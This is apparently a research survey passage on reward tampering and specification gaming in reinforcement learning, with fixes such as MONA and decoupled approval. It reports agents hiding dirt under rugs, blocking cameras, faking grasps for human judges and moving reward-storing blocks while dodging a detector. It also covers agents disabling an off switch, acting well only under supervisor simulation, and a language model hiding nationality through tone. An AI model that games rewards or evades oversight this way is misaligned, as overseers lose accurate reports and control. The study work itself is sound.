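The bucket and the false square were in fixed places, so an agent had to walk there to collect false reward. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) let an agent cause a false reading wherever it finds dirt. The agent is a cleaning robot on a five-by-five board, where four squares hold dirt and one holds a disposal bin.

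The robot has six actions, four of which move it. "Vacuum" picks up the dirt on its square or, at the bin, deposits the dirt it is carrying. The robot can carry only one unit at a time. "Cover" puts a rug over the dirt on its square. A cheap sensor counts the squares that are empty or covered, and the robot receives reward when the count rises. The true reward is one point for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin.

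Covering dirt takes one action on the spot and raises the count by one. Proper disposal takes a pick-up, a trip and a deposit, but the count rises at the pick-up, when the square becomes empty. The trip and the deposit don't raise it further and only free the robot to pick up the next unit.

Unlike the tomato agent in its bucket, the robot still observes the whole board, including the rugs, so it can tell a covered square from a clean one. Everitt and colleagues point out that when an agent and its reward function use the same observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to act. Here the reward function uses separate observations, so the robot doesn't have that reason.

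### Two covers and no deliveries

Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and always ended with a sensor count of 24, the maximum, and a true reward of 0. The other took dirt to the bin and averaged a count of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. The final counts are nearly equal, so the main advantage of covering is speed. With a discount factor of 0.95, a point that arrives ten steps later is worth 0.60 as much.

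Osei then trained a DQN agent on the sensor's reward for 500 episodes of 40 steps, all on one layout. Its final policy reached a sensor count of 23 and a true reward of 0, with two covers and no deliveries. A second agent trained for 800 episodes with a penalty for hiding or keeping dirt. It also reached a sensor count of 23, but it covered nothing and its true reward was 2 out of a possible 4.

The penalty is based on a cost, which is one point for every cover plus one point if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt then has one of four fates:

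| What happens to the dirt | Observed gain | True gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot picks it up and still has it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the observed gain equals the true gain plus the cost. Adding up all the dirt on the board gives

observed gain = true gain + cost.

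The cost therefore equals the amount by which the sensor overstates the cleaning. If the robot's cost were kept at or below K in every episode, its true gain would always be at least its observed gain minus K. Osei did not train an agent under such a limit, and a robot that did nothing would also satisfy it.

The reported figures are slightly inconsistent. At the start, 20 squares read as clean, since four are dirty and the bin isn't counted. Osei reports a gain of 2 and a cost of 2 for the first agent, which matches its two covers but would bring the count to 22, not 23. If the robot also picked up and kept a third unit, the count would be 23, but then the gain and the cost should both be 3. Osei does not explain the difference, though the true reward is 0 in either case.

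The second agent's figures do add up, since a true gain of 2 and a cost of 1 make a gain of 3, which brings the count to 23. But a cost of 1 without any covers means the robot was still carrying dirt at the end, although Osei says its policy involves no abandonment.

Even with the penalty, the robot may have had a reason to do this. Each point of cost takes 2 off the reward, so a cover earns 1 − 2 = −1 immediately. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while the penalty for keeping it comes only at the end of the episode. If the end is 14 steps away, the discounted penalty is 2 × 0.95^14 = 0.98, so picking up dirt brings a small net gain even if the robot never delivers it. The robot's observation also doesn't include the time, so it can't tell when an episode is about to end.

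### The shaping reward and the demonstrations

To help the first agent find the dirt, Osei added a shaping reward, which gives the agent a small bonus for getting closer to its next target (the nearest dirt or, if the robot is carrying some, the bin). Osei writes that without it, ε-greedy exploration gave too weak a signal to learn either covering or disposal in a practical amount of training. The hard part was probably learning to walk to the dirt, because the exploit itself can't have been hard to find. A robot moving at random spends about 4/25 of its time on dirty squares and picks "cover" one time in six, so it covers dirt roughly once per episode.

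This kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can affect which policy the agent learns first. When the robot picks up dirt, its remaining distance becomes the trip to the bin plus the trip from there to the next dirt. Suppose the next dirt is 3 squares away directly and 7 by way of the bin. At Osei's scale of 0.2 per square, covering the dirt brings an immediate reward of 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.43, while picking it up brings 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 7 = −0.33. The robot gets the difference back as it makes the trip, but a learner that has just started receives a positive reward for covering dirt and a negative one for picking it up.

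Apart from the difference in penalty, the second agent trained for 300 more episodes than the first, and half of every training batch came from 20 recorded episodes of a policy that took dirt to the bin. In an earlier version, Osei kept these demonstrations in the same memory as the agent's own experience. The memory held 10,000 steps, so new experience had replaced all the demonstrations by about episode 250, and the agent's true reward fell back toward the first agent's.

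This suggests the penalty was not enough by itself. It removed the incentive to cover dirt, but the agent still had to learn that delivering dirt was worthwhile, which it did from the demonstrations. Osei reports no agent with only the penalty or only the demonstrations, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The experiment used one layout and one trained agent of each kind, so it illustrates well how a model-free learner can come to hide dirt but is weak evidence about how often it would.

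Computing the penalty also requires information that the sensor doesn't provide. Ignoring discounting and shaping, the sensor's reward minus the cost equals the true reward. The second agent never received the true reward directly, but calculating its penalty required detecting every cover and checking the robot's load at the end. A designer who could do that in a real building could probably replace the sensor.

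### A box in front of a camera

Blocking a camera can take many actions, whereas hiding dirt takes one. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method meant to prevent multi-step exploits and tests it in Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four board on which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera looks along the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice.

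Ordinary PPO learned to do this. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original experiment's released data that, by the end, PPO used the exploit in 91.5% of episodes and showed the intended behaviour in 7.7%, averaged over ten trials of about a million steps each. This is stronger evidence than Osei's result because the starting positions varied and no single action blocked the camera.

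The push that blocks the camera earns no reward and carries a penalty of 0.01. The agent learns to make it only because training credits it with some of the reward from the second box. MONA removes this credit by training each action on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which reflects how well the agent could do the intended task from the resulting position. With MONA, PPO never finished with the exploit and did the intended task in 99.9% of episodes.

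The approval score alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate test, a planner that knew the board's rules and received the same kind of approval still blocked the camera once it took enough future steps into account. So in the PPO runs, the agent probably still blocked the camera by accident occasionally, but the later reward no longer reinforced the behavior.

### A hand between the camera and the object

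In the best-known case of this kind, the sensor was a person watching a screen. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, reports that the people judging the robot saw the scene from a single viewpoint.

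The training method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and a model-free algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict reward in a way that fits the person's choices.

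For two clips A and B, the reward model's predicted rewards over each clip add up to R_A and R_B. The method assumes that the person prefers B with probability

exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Suppose clip A shows the hand beside the object and clip B shows it in front of the object, appearing to hold it. If people choose B nine times out of ten, then, ignoring a small allowance for human error, the formula fits best when R_B exceeds R_A by ln 9, or about 2.2. Training then makes the policy more likely to put the hand in front of the object. The next clips come from this new policy, so people compare one apparent grasp with another and choose the more convincing one.

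If a real grasp and a false one looked the same to the evaluators, each would win half the comparisons between them, so the two would earn equal reward. The real grasp takes much finer control of the hand, so the learner is likely to find the false one first. The agent doesn't need to represent a camera or a judge to do this. The policy was only maximizing a predicted reward, though OpenAI's post says such policies "trick the evaluators".

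The judges weren't careless. Contractors who judged other tasks for the same project had instructions to decide only on events they saw in the clip. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reproduces those instructions. A person who follows that rule and sees an apparent grasp should prefer the clip that shows it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) generalizes the problem by showing that, if each state always produces the same observation, training on human comparisons selects the policy whose observations look best to the evaluator. This result concerns incentives and doesn't show that a learner will find such a policy. The robot hand did find one, but OpenAI's short account gives no success rates or number of seeds. The research paper doesn't include grasping among its tasks.

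OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the learning algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped the judges estimate depth. A hand in front of an object no longer appeared to be grasping it, so the judges stopped preferring those clips. The lines correct only this illusion, and other blind spots would need their own fixes.

More recent work shows that a false success doesn't have to look better than a real one. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Over five runs, the rate at which the arm opened the middle drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which it opened a wrong one rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record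 of the task, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

On average, Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer no higher than opening the right one, but well above most of the arm's early attempts, which barely moved any drawer. Luo and colleagues conclude that training makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. That probably applies to the robot hand too, because early in training the alternatives to a false grasp are mostly clips in which the hand is nowhere near the object.

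### Tampering or gaming a proxy

In the drawer experiment, the camera accurately showed what happened, but the reward model scored it incorrectly. Researchers usually call this gaming a proxy, in which the agent exploits a flaw in a measure that stands in for the real goal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats gaming and reward tampering as separate problems.

Misleading a sensor isn't clearly either reward gaming or reward tampering. Leike and colleagues treated the tomato bucket as reward gaming. Everitt and colleagues generally exclude gaming from reward tampering, but they call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming". Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, likewise count subverting several measurements at once as a type of specification gaming, another name for exploiting a flawed objective.

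Everitt and colleagues do offer a usable test. It asks how the reward function's input depends on the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent tampers with the input if it changes this relationship beyond the range that the designer intended. Turning a camera is normally within that range. Putting a picture in front of it is not, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Applied to the cases here, along with a hypothetical one from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the test gives roughly these answers:

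| Case | What happens to the reading | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A robot paid for using bleach pours it down the drain | The amount of bleach is correct | Gaming |
| An arm opens the wrong drawer | The image is correct, but the model scores it badly | Gaming |
| A robot picks up dirt and keeps it | The square really is empty | Gaming |
| A robot covers dirt with a rug | A dirty square reads as clean | Input tampering |
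| A box blocks the camera | The camera misses boxes going into the hole | Tampering with the sensor that ends the episode |
| A hand hides the object from the judges | They cannot see whether the hand is holding it | Input tampering |

Osei's cost thus combines covers, which falsify the reading, with undelivered pick-ups, which do not. The robot hand may also be a case of feedback tampering, in which an agent influences how its reward function is trained. The judges' mistaken choices changed the reward model that scored all later behaviour, so their effect went beyond a single false reading.

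As on the rocks-and-diamonds board, some of these answers depend on how one describes the reward. Osei's formula explicitly counts covered squares as clean. Osei classifies covering dirt as gaming, which fits a literal reading of the formula, where the rule itself is mistaken. But if the formula describes a sensor that can't see under rugs, covering dirt is input tampering.

The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A better reward model can in principle fix gaming, but an agent that can bypass or rewrite the reward model could do the same to a better one. By that standard, hiding dirt under a rug and faking a grasp with the robot hand are closer to gaming than the word "tampering" suggests. A sensor that detected dirt under rugs would remove the reward for covering it, much as the white lines removed the reward for the false grasp.

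## Movable blocks that store the reward

The tomato bucket, the rug and the false grasp all changed what the reward was computed from. The simulator then passed the computed reward straight to the learning algorithm, so it arrived intact. *REALab* (2020), by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a simulated 3D world without this protected route, where the reward has to pass through objects that the agent can push or throw.

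Each of these objects, called a register, is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them represents a number. At every step, the designer's program calculates the reward and writes it into the register, and the learning algorithm then reads the number back from the blocks. If the agent disturbs the "offset" block, only the next reading is wrong, but disturbing the "base" block makes every later reading wrong too, presumably because each new reward resets the offset block but not the base block. An agent that moved the base block far enough to add 20 to the reading would collect an extra 20 at every remaining step.

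This is reward tampering but not input tampering, because the agent changes the reward function's output afterwards and leaves the function and its input as designed. REALab's formal description is the extended corrupt reward decision process, in which feedback can also be a supervisor's rating of an action.

### Apples behind a locked door

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several model-free agents in this world. In their main task, Unlock Door, the agent moves through rooms with a first-person view and collects apples within a time limit. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy without tampering is to gather the small ones first.

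The basic agent was R2D2, a descendant of DQN with a memory for earlier observations. Most agents trained for eight hours, or roughly 100 million steps, with 80 copies acting in parallel. The agents with standard reinforcement learning trained for 24 hours. An episode counted as tampering if the number written to the register and the number read from it ever differed by more than 10.

Two of the agents learned from reward. "Standard RL" read its reward from the blocks, while the "non-embedded" agent received the true reward directly. The other four learned from approval, a score for how good a particular action is. The "QL" versions use Q-learning, and the "PG" versions use a policy gradient method based on PPO. "DA" stands for decoupled approval, the safeguard the experiment was designed to test.

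| Agent | What it learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | Reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Non-embedded | True reward, received directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval QL | Approval of the action it took, read from the blocks | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL | Approval of a separately drawn action, read from the blocks | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval PG | Approval of the action it took, read from the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
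| DA-PG | Approval of a separately drawn action, read from the blocks | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent learned to move one block to a position that gave a high reading. It collected the equivalent of one small apple per episode, while its observed returns were roughly 300 times the scale of the non-embedded agent's. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent has to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes there and had a true return of 1.6, compared with 14.1 for the non-embedded agent.

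This extends the evidence from the small boards considerably. The agent had to learn from images and could disturb the blocks in many ways, yet it still learned to tamper without planning or being told what the blocks were for. However, the figures average only two seeds, each tested on 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds for the other agents but by 20% across three seeds of standard RL, so the 78% is only a rough figure. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the enormous observed returns made training unstable.

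### A detector that the agent learned to avoid

An obvious remedy is to penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect it, using labelled episodes from agents that tampered and agents that did not. They then reduced the standard agent's reward according to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that probability exceeded one half.

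Beforehand, the detector had caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent not used in its training. It also worked on the non-embedded agent, whose tampering rate fell from 6% to 2% with almost no loss of return. But the agent that read its reward from the blocks ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, with a true return of 1.2. It had learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

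The agent took longer to learn this than the standard agent took to learn plain tampering. But the detector changed which kind of tampering earned reward, and by trial and error the agent found a kind that the detector's training examples had not covered. A designer who watched only the detector's output might have concluded that training had removed the tampering. If the detector can still recognise the tampering, Uesato and colleagues suggest that it is safer to keep the detector out of the reward and use it to decide whether to deploy the finished agent.

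### Why the non-embedded agent tampered at all

The non-embedded agent has no incentive to touch the blocks, because their positions don't affect its reward. But the blocks stand in the rooms where it looks for apples, and if it runs into one, it changes the number by accident. The measure of tampering doesn't distinguish these accidents from learned tampering, because it records only the size of the error in the reading.

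The 6% therefore estimates how often an agent that has learned the task disturbs the register by accident. The standard agent's 78% is clearly a sign of learned tampering, while DA-PG's 6% is not. The estimate depends on where the agent goes. The corresponding figure on Seek-Avoid was 1%, and an agent that took a different route to the apples in the same rooms could have a different accident rate even with the same incentives.

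When a standard agent accidentally bumps a block and raises the reading, it gets its first reward for moving a block. The non-embedded agent learns nothing about tampering from the same bump, because its training reward doesn't change.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The approval agents have a discount factor of 0, so they consider only the immediate score, and that score has to account for the future. Uesato and colleagues defined an action's approval as its value, as learned by the non-embedded agent, minus the average value of all the available actions. If three actions had values of 12, 10 and 8, their approvals would be 2, 0 and −2. In a real application, a person would supply these scores.

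This approver ignored the blocks and did not penalize disturbing them. The scores also passed through the register, so an agent could still raise them by moving a block.

Short-sightedness alone reduced tampering from 78% to 26% with Q-learning and to 18% with policy gradients. The approval agents gathered apples as intended until their route took them past a block. Then they picked it up or threw it, received a high reading, and went back to the apples. They did not go looking for blocks, because a step toward a distant block earned them nothing extra immediately.

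Part of the improvement over standard RL comes from the teacher. The approval agents received a good judgment of every action from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, while the standard agent had only the apples and the blocks to learn from. Measuring the effect of decoupling therefore requires comparing each approval agent with its decoupled version.

*MONA* used similar training against multi-step exploits on the camera board. Such training does not prevent tampering through a single action that is rewarded immediately, such as throwing a block within reach. Its protection therefore depends on how much one action can do. Uesato and colleagues note that if an action is an instruction to a lower-level controller, it could set off a sequence of movements that ends in tampering.

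### Scoring an action that the agent did not take

Decoupled approval addresses the case where the agent can reach the block that stores the reward. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first and submits the second to the supervisor for a score, which changes only the probability or value of the submitted action. The two actions are sometimes the same, but only by chance.

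Suppose an agent can either do the task, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes next. Uesato and colleagues use a case with these numbers. There are four possible combinations:

| Action carried out | Action scored | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | 1 |
| Task | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Task | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

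An ordinary approval agent encounters only the first and last rows, where tampering appears to be worth 10 and the task 1. A decoupled agent encounters all four rows. If it is equally likely to choose either action, the average score is (1 + 11)/2 = 6 for the task and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for tampering. If it tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p for the task and 10p for tampering, so the task always scores 1 more, which is its true advantage.

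The general argument takes only a few lines. A policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

observed approval × ∇ log π(k),

where π(k) is the probability of the query k, and ∇ log π(k) is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make k more likely. Write the observed approval as δ(k) + c, where δ(k) is the true approval of the query and c is the corruption. The average update is then

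E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c ∇ log π(k)].

The first term is the update that an agent with uncorrupted feedback would receive. In the second, c depends on the action that the agent carried out. Since the agent drew that action independently of k, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]. The second factor is always zero:

E[∇ log π(k)] = Σ π(k) ∇ log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0.

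The probabilities must add up to 1, so a bonus given equally to every query can't make them all more likely, and the corruption cancels out of the average update. In ordinary approval, the action carried out is also the action scored, so c depends on k and the second term doesn't split.

The cancellation holds only on average, so a single update may still push the agent toward tampering. In the two-action case with random starting values, DA-PG preferred the task on more than 80% of steps in 95 of 100 runs, and ordinary approval did so in none. The other five DA-PG runs started with such a strong preference for tampering that the agent hardly ever tried the task. On 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions each, DA-PG came within 20% of the approver's true return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%.

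On Unlock Door, decoupling lowered the tampering rate from 26% to 12% with Q-learning and from 18% to 6% with policy gradients. These differences are much larger than the variation between seeds, although there were only two seeds. The return rose clearly with Q-learning, but the gain with policy gradients, from 13.4 to 13.7, is too small to mean much.

The Seek-Avoid task gave no evidence for or against decoupling, because all the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without it. The researchers had trained the approver for that task to penalise tampering, which may have been enough to keep the rate low.

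### Convergence incentives and update incentives

Everitt and colleagues assume in their causal diagrams that the agent maximises a known objective. Uesato and colleagues instead start from the learning algorithm and ask how it changes the policy. They define two kinds of incentive.

A learning algorithm has a convergence incentive for a policy if its successive policies converge to that policy with probability 1. The incentive is aligned if the final policy chooses the actions with the highest true approval in every state. This definition does not consider whether the agent will explore enough to reach that policy.

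An update incentive concerns the next step. It is aligned if, in every state, the average update never lowers the expected true approval. In the two-action case, suppose the policy stores its preference for tampering as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The average change for an ordinary approval agent is then proportional to

p(1 − p) × (10 − 1),

which is positive, so the agent becomes more likely to tamper. For the decoupled agent the bracket is 10p − (1 + 10p) = −1, and it becomes less likely to.

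Because of the factor p(1 − p), the average push toward tampering depends on how often the ordinary agent already tampers. The push is 2.25 if the agent tampers half the time, but about 0.009 if it tampers once in a thousand steps. The update incentive favors tampering from the start, but it remains weak until the agent has tampered fairly often.

Uesato and colleagues prove that DA-QL with a table of values has an aligned convergence incentive. The difference between the values of any two actions converges to the difference in their true approval. They also prove that DA-PG has an aligned update incentive in a simple case, where the policy is an adjustable mixture of two fixed policies. They do not prove that a neural network trained with DA-PG will converge to the best policy.

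The Q-learning version also needs a correction that is easy to overlook. Drawing the two actions independently at each step is not enough, because the policy changes during training and affects both draws. Suppose the two-action agent spends one long period tampering 95% of the time and another, equally long, tampering 5% of the time. The average scores would be:

| | Task | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
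| When the agent mostly tampers | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| When the agent mostly does the task | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Over all queries in both periods | 1.95 | 9.05 |

The task scores higher than tampering in each period but far lower overall. This is because most queries about tampering come from the first period, when the agent's own tampering inflates every score, and most queries about the task come from the second. An agent that averages the scores for each action would learn to tamper, even though no query affected its own score.

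The remedy is to divide the size of each update by the probability of the query, so that rare queries count for more. Both periods then have equal weight for both actions, and the averages become 6 and 5. With this correction, DA-QL preferred the task on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs. Without it, DA-QL did so in only 15 runs, and ordinary approval did so in none. On Unlock Door, leaving out the correction raised the tampering rate from 12% to 19%. The two versions received the same kind of feedback, so knowing the feedback isn't enough to predict what an agent will learn.

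### What decoupling assumes

The proof requires the corruption to be additive and query-independent. Tampering may add any fixed amount to the feedback in a given state, as long as the amount doesn't depend on which action the supervisor is scoring. The No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues showed that some restriction on corruption is necessary.

Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if tampering raises the scores of tampering in particular, as when an assistant persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good. Suppose the extra 10 in the two-action case went only to queries about tampering. If the agent tampered with probability p, the task would score 1 and tampering would score 10p on average. The updates would still discourage tampering if the agent did it less than a tenth of the time, but would reinforce it above that rate.

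Some protection therefore remains if the agent rarely tampers at first. An ordinary approval agent would receive a score of 10 every time it tampered, while the decoupled agent receives it only when it draws tampering twice, which happens with probability p². Uesato and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain the results in REALab, where the blocks don't strictly satisfy the assumption either.

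A constant shift is harmless here only because approval depends on differences between scores. The researchers also trained agents to imitate a demonstrator. The register stored the demonstrator's actions as whole numbers, so adding a constant would turn one action into another. When these agents had to read the demonstrations from the blocks, one kept about half of its return and another about a quarter.

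The supervisor's judgments also have to be accurate, which may be harder with decoupling because the supervisor has to imagine the results of an action that nobody takes. In the experiments, the judgments came from a network trained on true rewards. Heath tried learned approval on the camera board but did not match the performance of exact approval.

The basis for the approval also matters. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes decoupling as a particularly pure form of process-based feedback, in which the supervisor judges each action and the score does not depend directly on the outcome. *MONA* tested a related method that did use outcomes. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a second, frozen model then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers scored each rewrite by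 how well that decision turned out, in data where nationality predicted the right answer. The first model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its rewrite. Because the second model was frozen, it could not learn to cooperate, but the first could still learn what influenced its decisions.

Decoupling doesn't rule out accidental tampering, even if all the assumptions hold. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat it as one example of a broader approach, in which an agent learns only from the effects of its actions that don't pass through some vulnerable part of the world. They point out that this is safe only if the vulnerable part can withstand careless behaviour. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Register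 blocks are less sturdy, since an agent looking for apples can knock them out of place.

### When something changes the agent's actions

Learning rules also differ in how they respond to interference with the agent's actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested this on two more of DeepMind's boards. On one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. Q-learning left the button alone, while a version of Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, learned to press it.

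The two methods differ in one term of the update. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the supervisor will prevent that action, so interruptions never lower the value of the steps that lead to them. This version of Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so its values fall when the supervisor stops the agent. On the other board, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves partly random. Ignoring the action actually taken was a disadvantage there, and Q-learning drank the whisky while Sarsa avoided it.

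A third method, evolution strategies, tries out variations of a whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward. Langlois and Everitt gave an agent trained this way a choice between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, with a 10% chance of ending up in the other. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy would exploit the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3.

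In all 100 runs, evolution strategies found the policy that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. That policy earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, compared with 1.8 for completing the task in both. Q-learning attempted the exploit in both, and the supervisor kept catching it. Evolution strategies had no model of the supervisor and only compared the total rewards of different policies. The environment had only three states and a handful of actions, though, so there were few policies to compare.

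## A maze agent with a button that satisfies its own needs

In most of the experiments so far, tampering earned the agent more observed reward than the task did. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests a case where tampering earns less. An agent that presses a button and ignores the task can earn a reward of at most 0.75 per episode, while a good solution to the task earns nearly twice as much. Agents with the button still almost never learned the task.

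The button acts on an intrinsic reward, which the agent's own program produces and adds to the reward from the task. Designers use intrinsic rewards when the task's reward is sparse, so that the agent has something to learn from before it first succeeds. Metoyer tested an assumption many of them make, that an intrinsic reward with a fixed upper limit is safe because the agent can gain little by exploiting it.

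### Three needs and a reset

The experiments use two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small boards. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. According to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page, the key is in another room and the agent gets no clue to its location. In both tasks, the agent sees only a 7-by-7 block of squares.

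An agent that succeeds at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/T, where T is the time limit. Solving DoorKey in 18 steps earns 0.97. An agent that fails earns nothing, even if it found the key and opened the door. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page warns that this sparse reward makes the task difficult for classical methods.

To help, Metoyer gave the agent three needs. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step:

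| Need | What relieves it in DoorKey | How far it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | A view the agent has not yet had in this episode | 0.1 |
| Grasp | Picking up an object | To 0 |
| Open | Opening, closing or unlocking a door | To 0 |

The button experiments used two growth rates for needs. An unrelieved need reaches its maximum after 80 steps at the slow rate (1/160 per step) and after 20 steps at the fast rate (1/40 per step).

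The drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs. It starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The intrinsic reward at each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. Ignoring the growth of the needs over time, picking up the key at the start removes the grasp need and gives a reward of 0.25, and a new view lowers the explore need from 0.5 to 0.4 and gives a reward of 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. On a step that relieves no need, the needs grow, so the reward is slightly negative.

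The idea comes from a theory of animal behaviour that Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In this theory, an outcome rewards an animal to the extent that it brings the animal's body closer to its ideal state, such as the right temperature or blood sugar level.

MiniGrid agents have seven actions, and the seventh, "done", normally does nothing in these two tasks. In some runs, Metoyer turned it into a button that sets all three needs to 0, so pressing it at the start of an episode immediately gives a reward of 0.75. This is input tampering, since the needs are inputs to the reward function. The agent observes its needs along with the board but isn't told what they are for. It doesn't have to search for the button, since a random action has a one in seven chance of pressing it.

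### Why relief can't exceed 0.75

Without discounting, the intrinsic rewards of an episode with T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The final drive can't be below 0, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk in the hills, where the net change in height depends only on the heights at the start and end.

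The sum still holds when the agent presses the button, because a press only moves the drive to 0. After the first press, further presses only restore the reward the agent has lost since the previous one. At the slow rate, each need grows to 10/160 = 0.0625 in the ten steps after a press, and the drive grows to about 0.012. The agent loses about 0.012 of reward over those steps, and a second press returns it.

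Discounting leaves the cap in place. D₁ now enters as −D₁ from the first reward and as +γD₁ from the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Treating every drive this way gives a total of

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T.

The terms after D₀ can only lower the total. With γ = 0.99, as in these experiments, an agent gets close to 0.75 by keeping its needs low from early on.

An episode that ends without success therefore returns at most 0.75. Success adds almost 1 in DoorKey, but that alone doesn't prove that solving is better, because relief can be negative. An agent that finishes with all three needs at their maximum has a drive of 3, so its total relief is 0.75 − 3 = −2.25.

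Metoyer therefore found the shortest solution on 200 layouts of each task and calculated what it would return. A typical DoorKey solution takes 17 steps. If the agent presses the button once and then follows that route at the slow rate, the task's reward is worth 0.82 after discounting. The relief adds about 0.74, because the new views, the key and the door keep the needs low along the way, and the total is about 1.56. The lowest discounted returns on any of the 200 layouts were:

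| Task and growth rate | Shortest solution, no press | Shortest solution, one or two presses |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow | 1.419 | 1.481 |
| DoorKey, fast | 1.187 | 1.462 |
| KeyCorridor, slow | 1.540 | 1.558 |

So an ideal agent would press the button once or twice and then solve the task, gaining very little from the presses. On a smaller DoorKey-style board, where Metoyer computed the best policy exactly, the presses added 0.012 to the return at the slow rate and 0.048 at the fast one.

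The comparison is close only when needs grow much faster. At 1/20 per step, a rate Metoyer used when training without the button, the shortest solution returned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts. A route that drops the key once and picks it up again still returned at least 0.966 on all of them.

Metoyer made the calculations for the 200 layouts after the training runs and assumed an agent that sees the whole board. The best policy for an agent with a 7-by-7 view could be different. However, agents without the button solved both tasks with that view, so the smaller view didn't make the tasks unsolvable.

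### Agents with and without the button

Metoyer trained PPO agents for 2 million steps each, with 20 seeds per setting. A seed counted as solving the task if it succeeded in an average of at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

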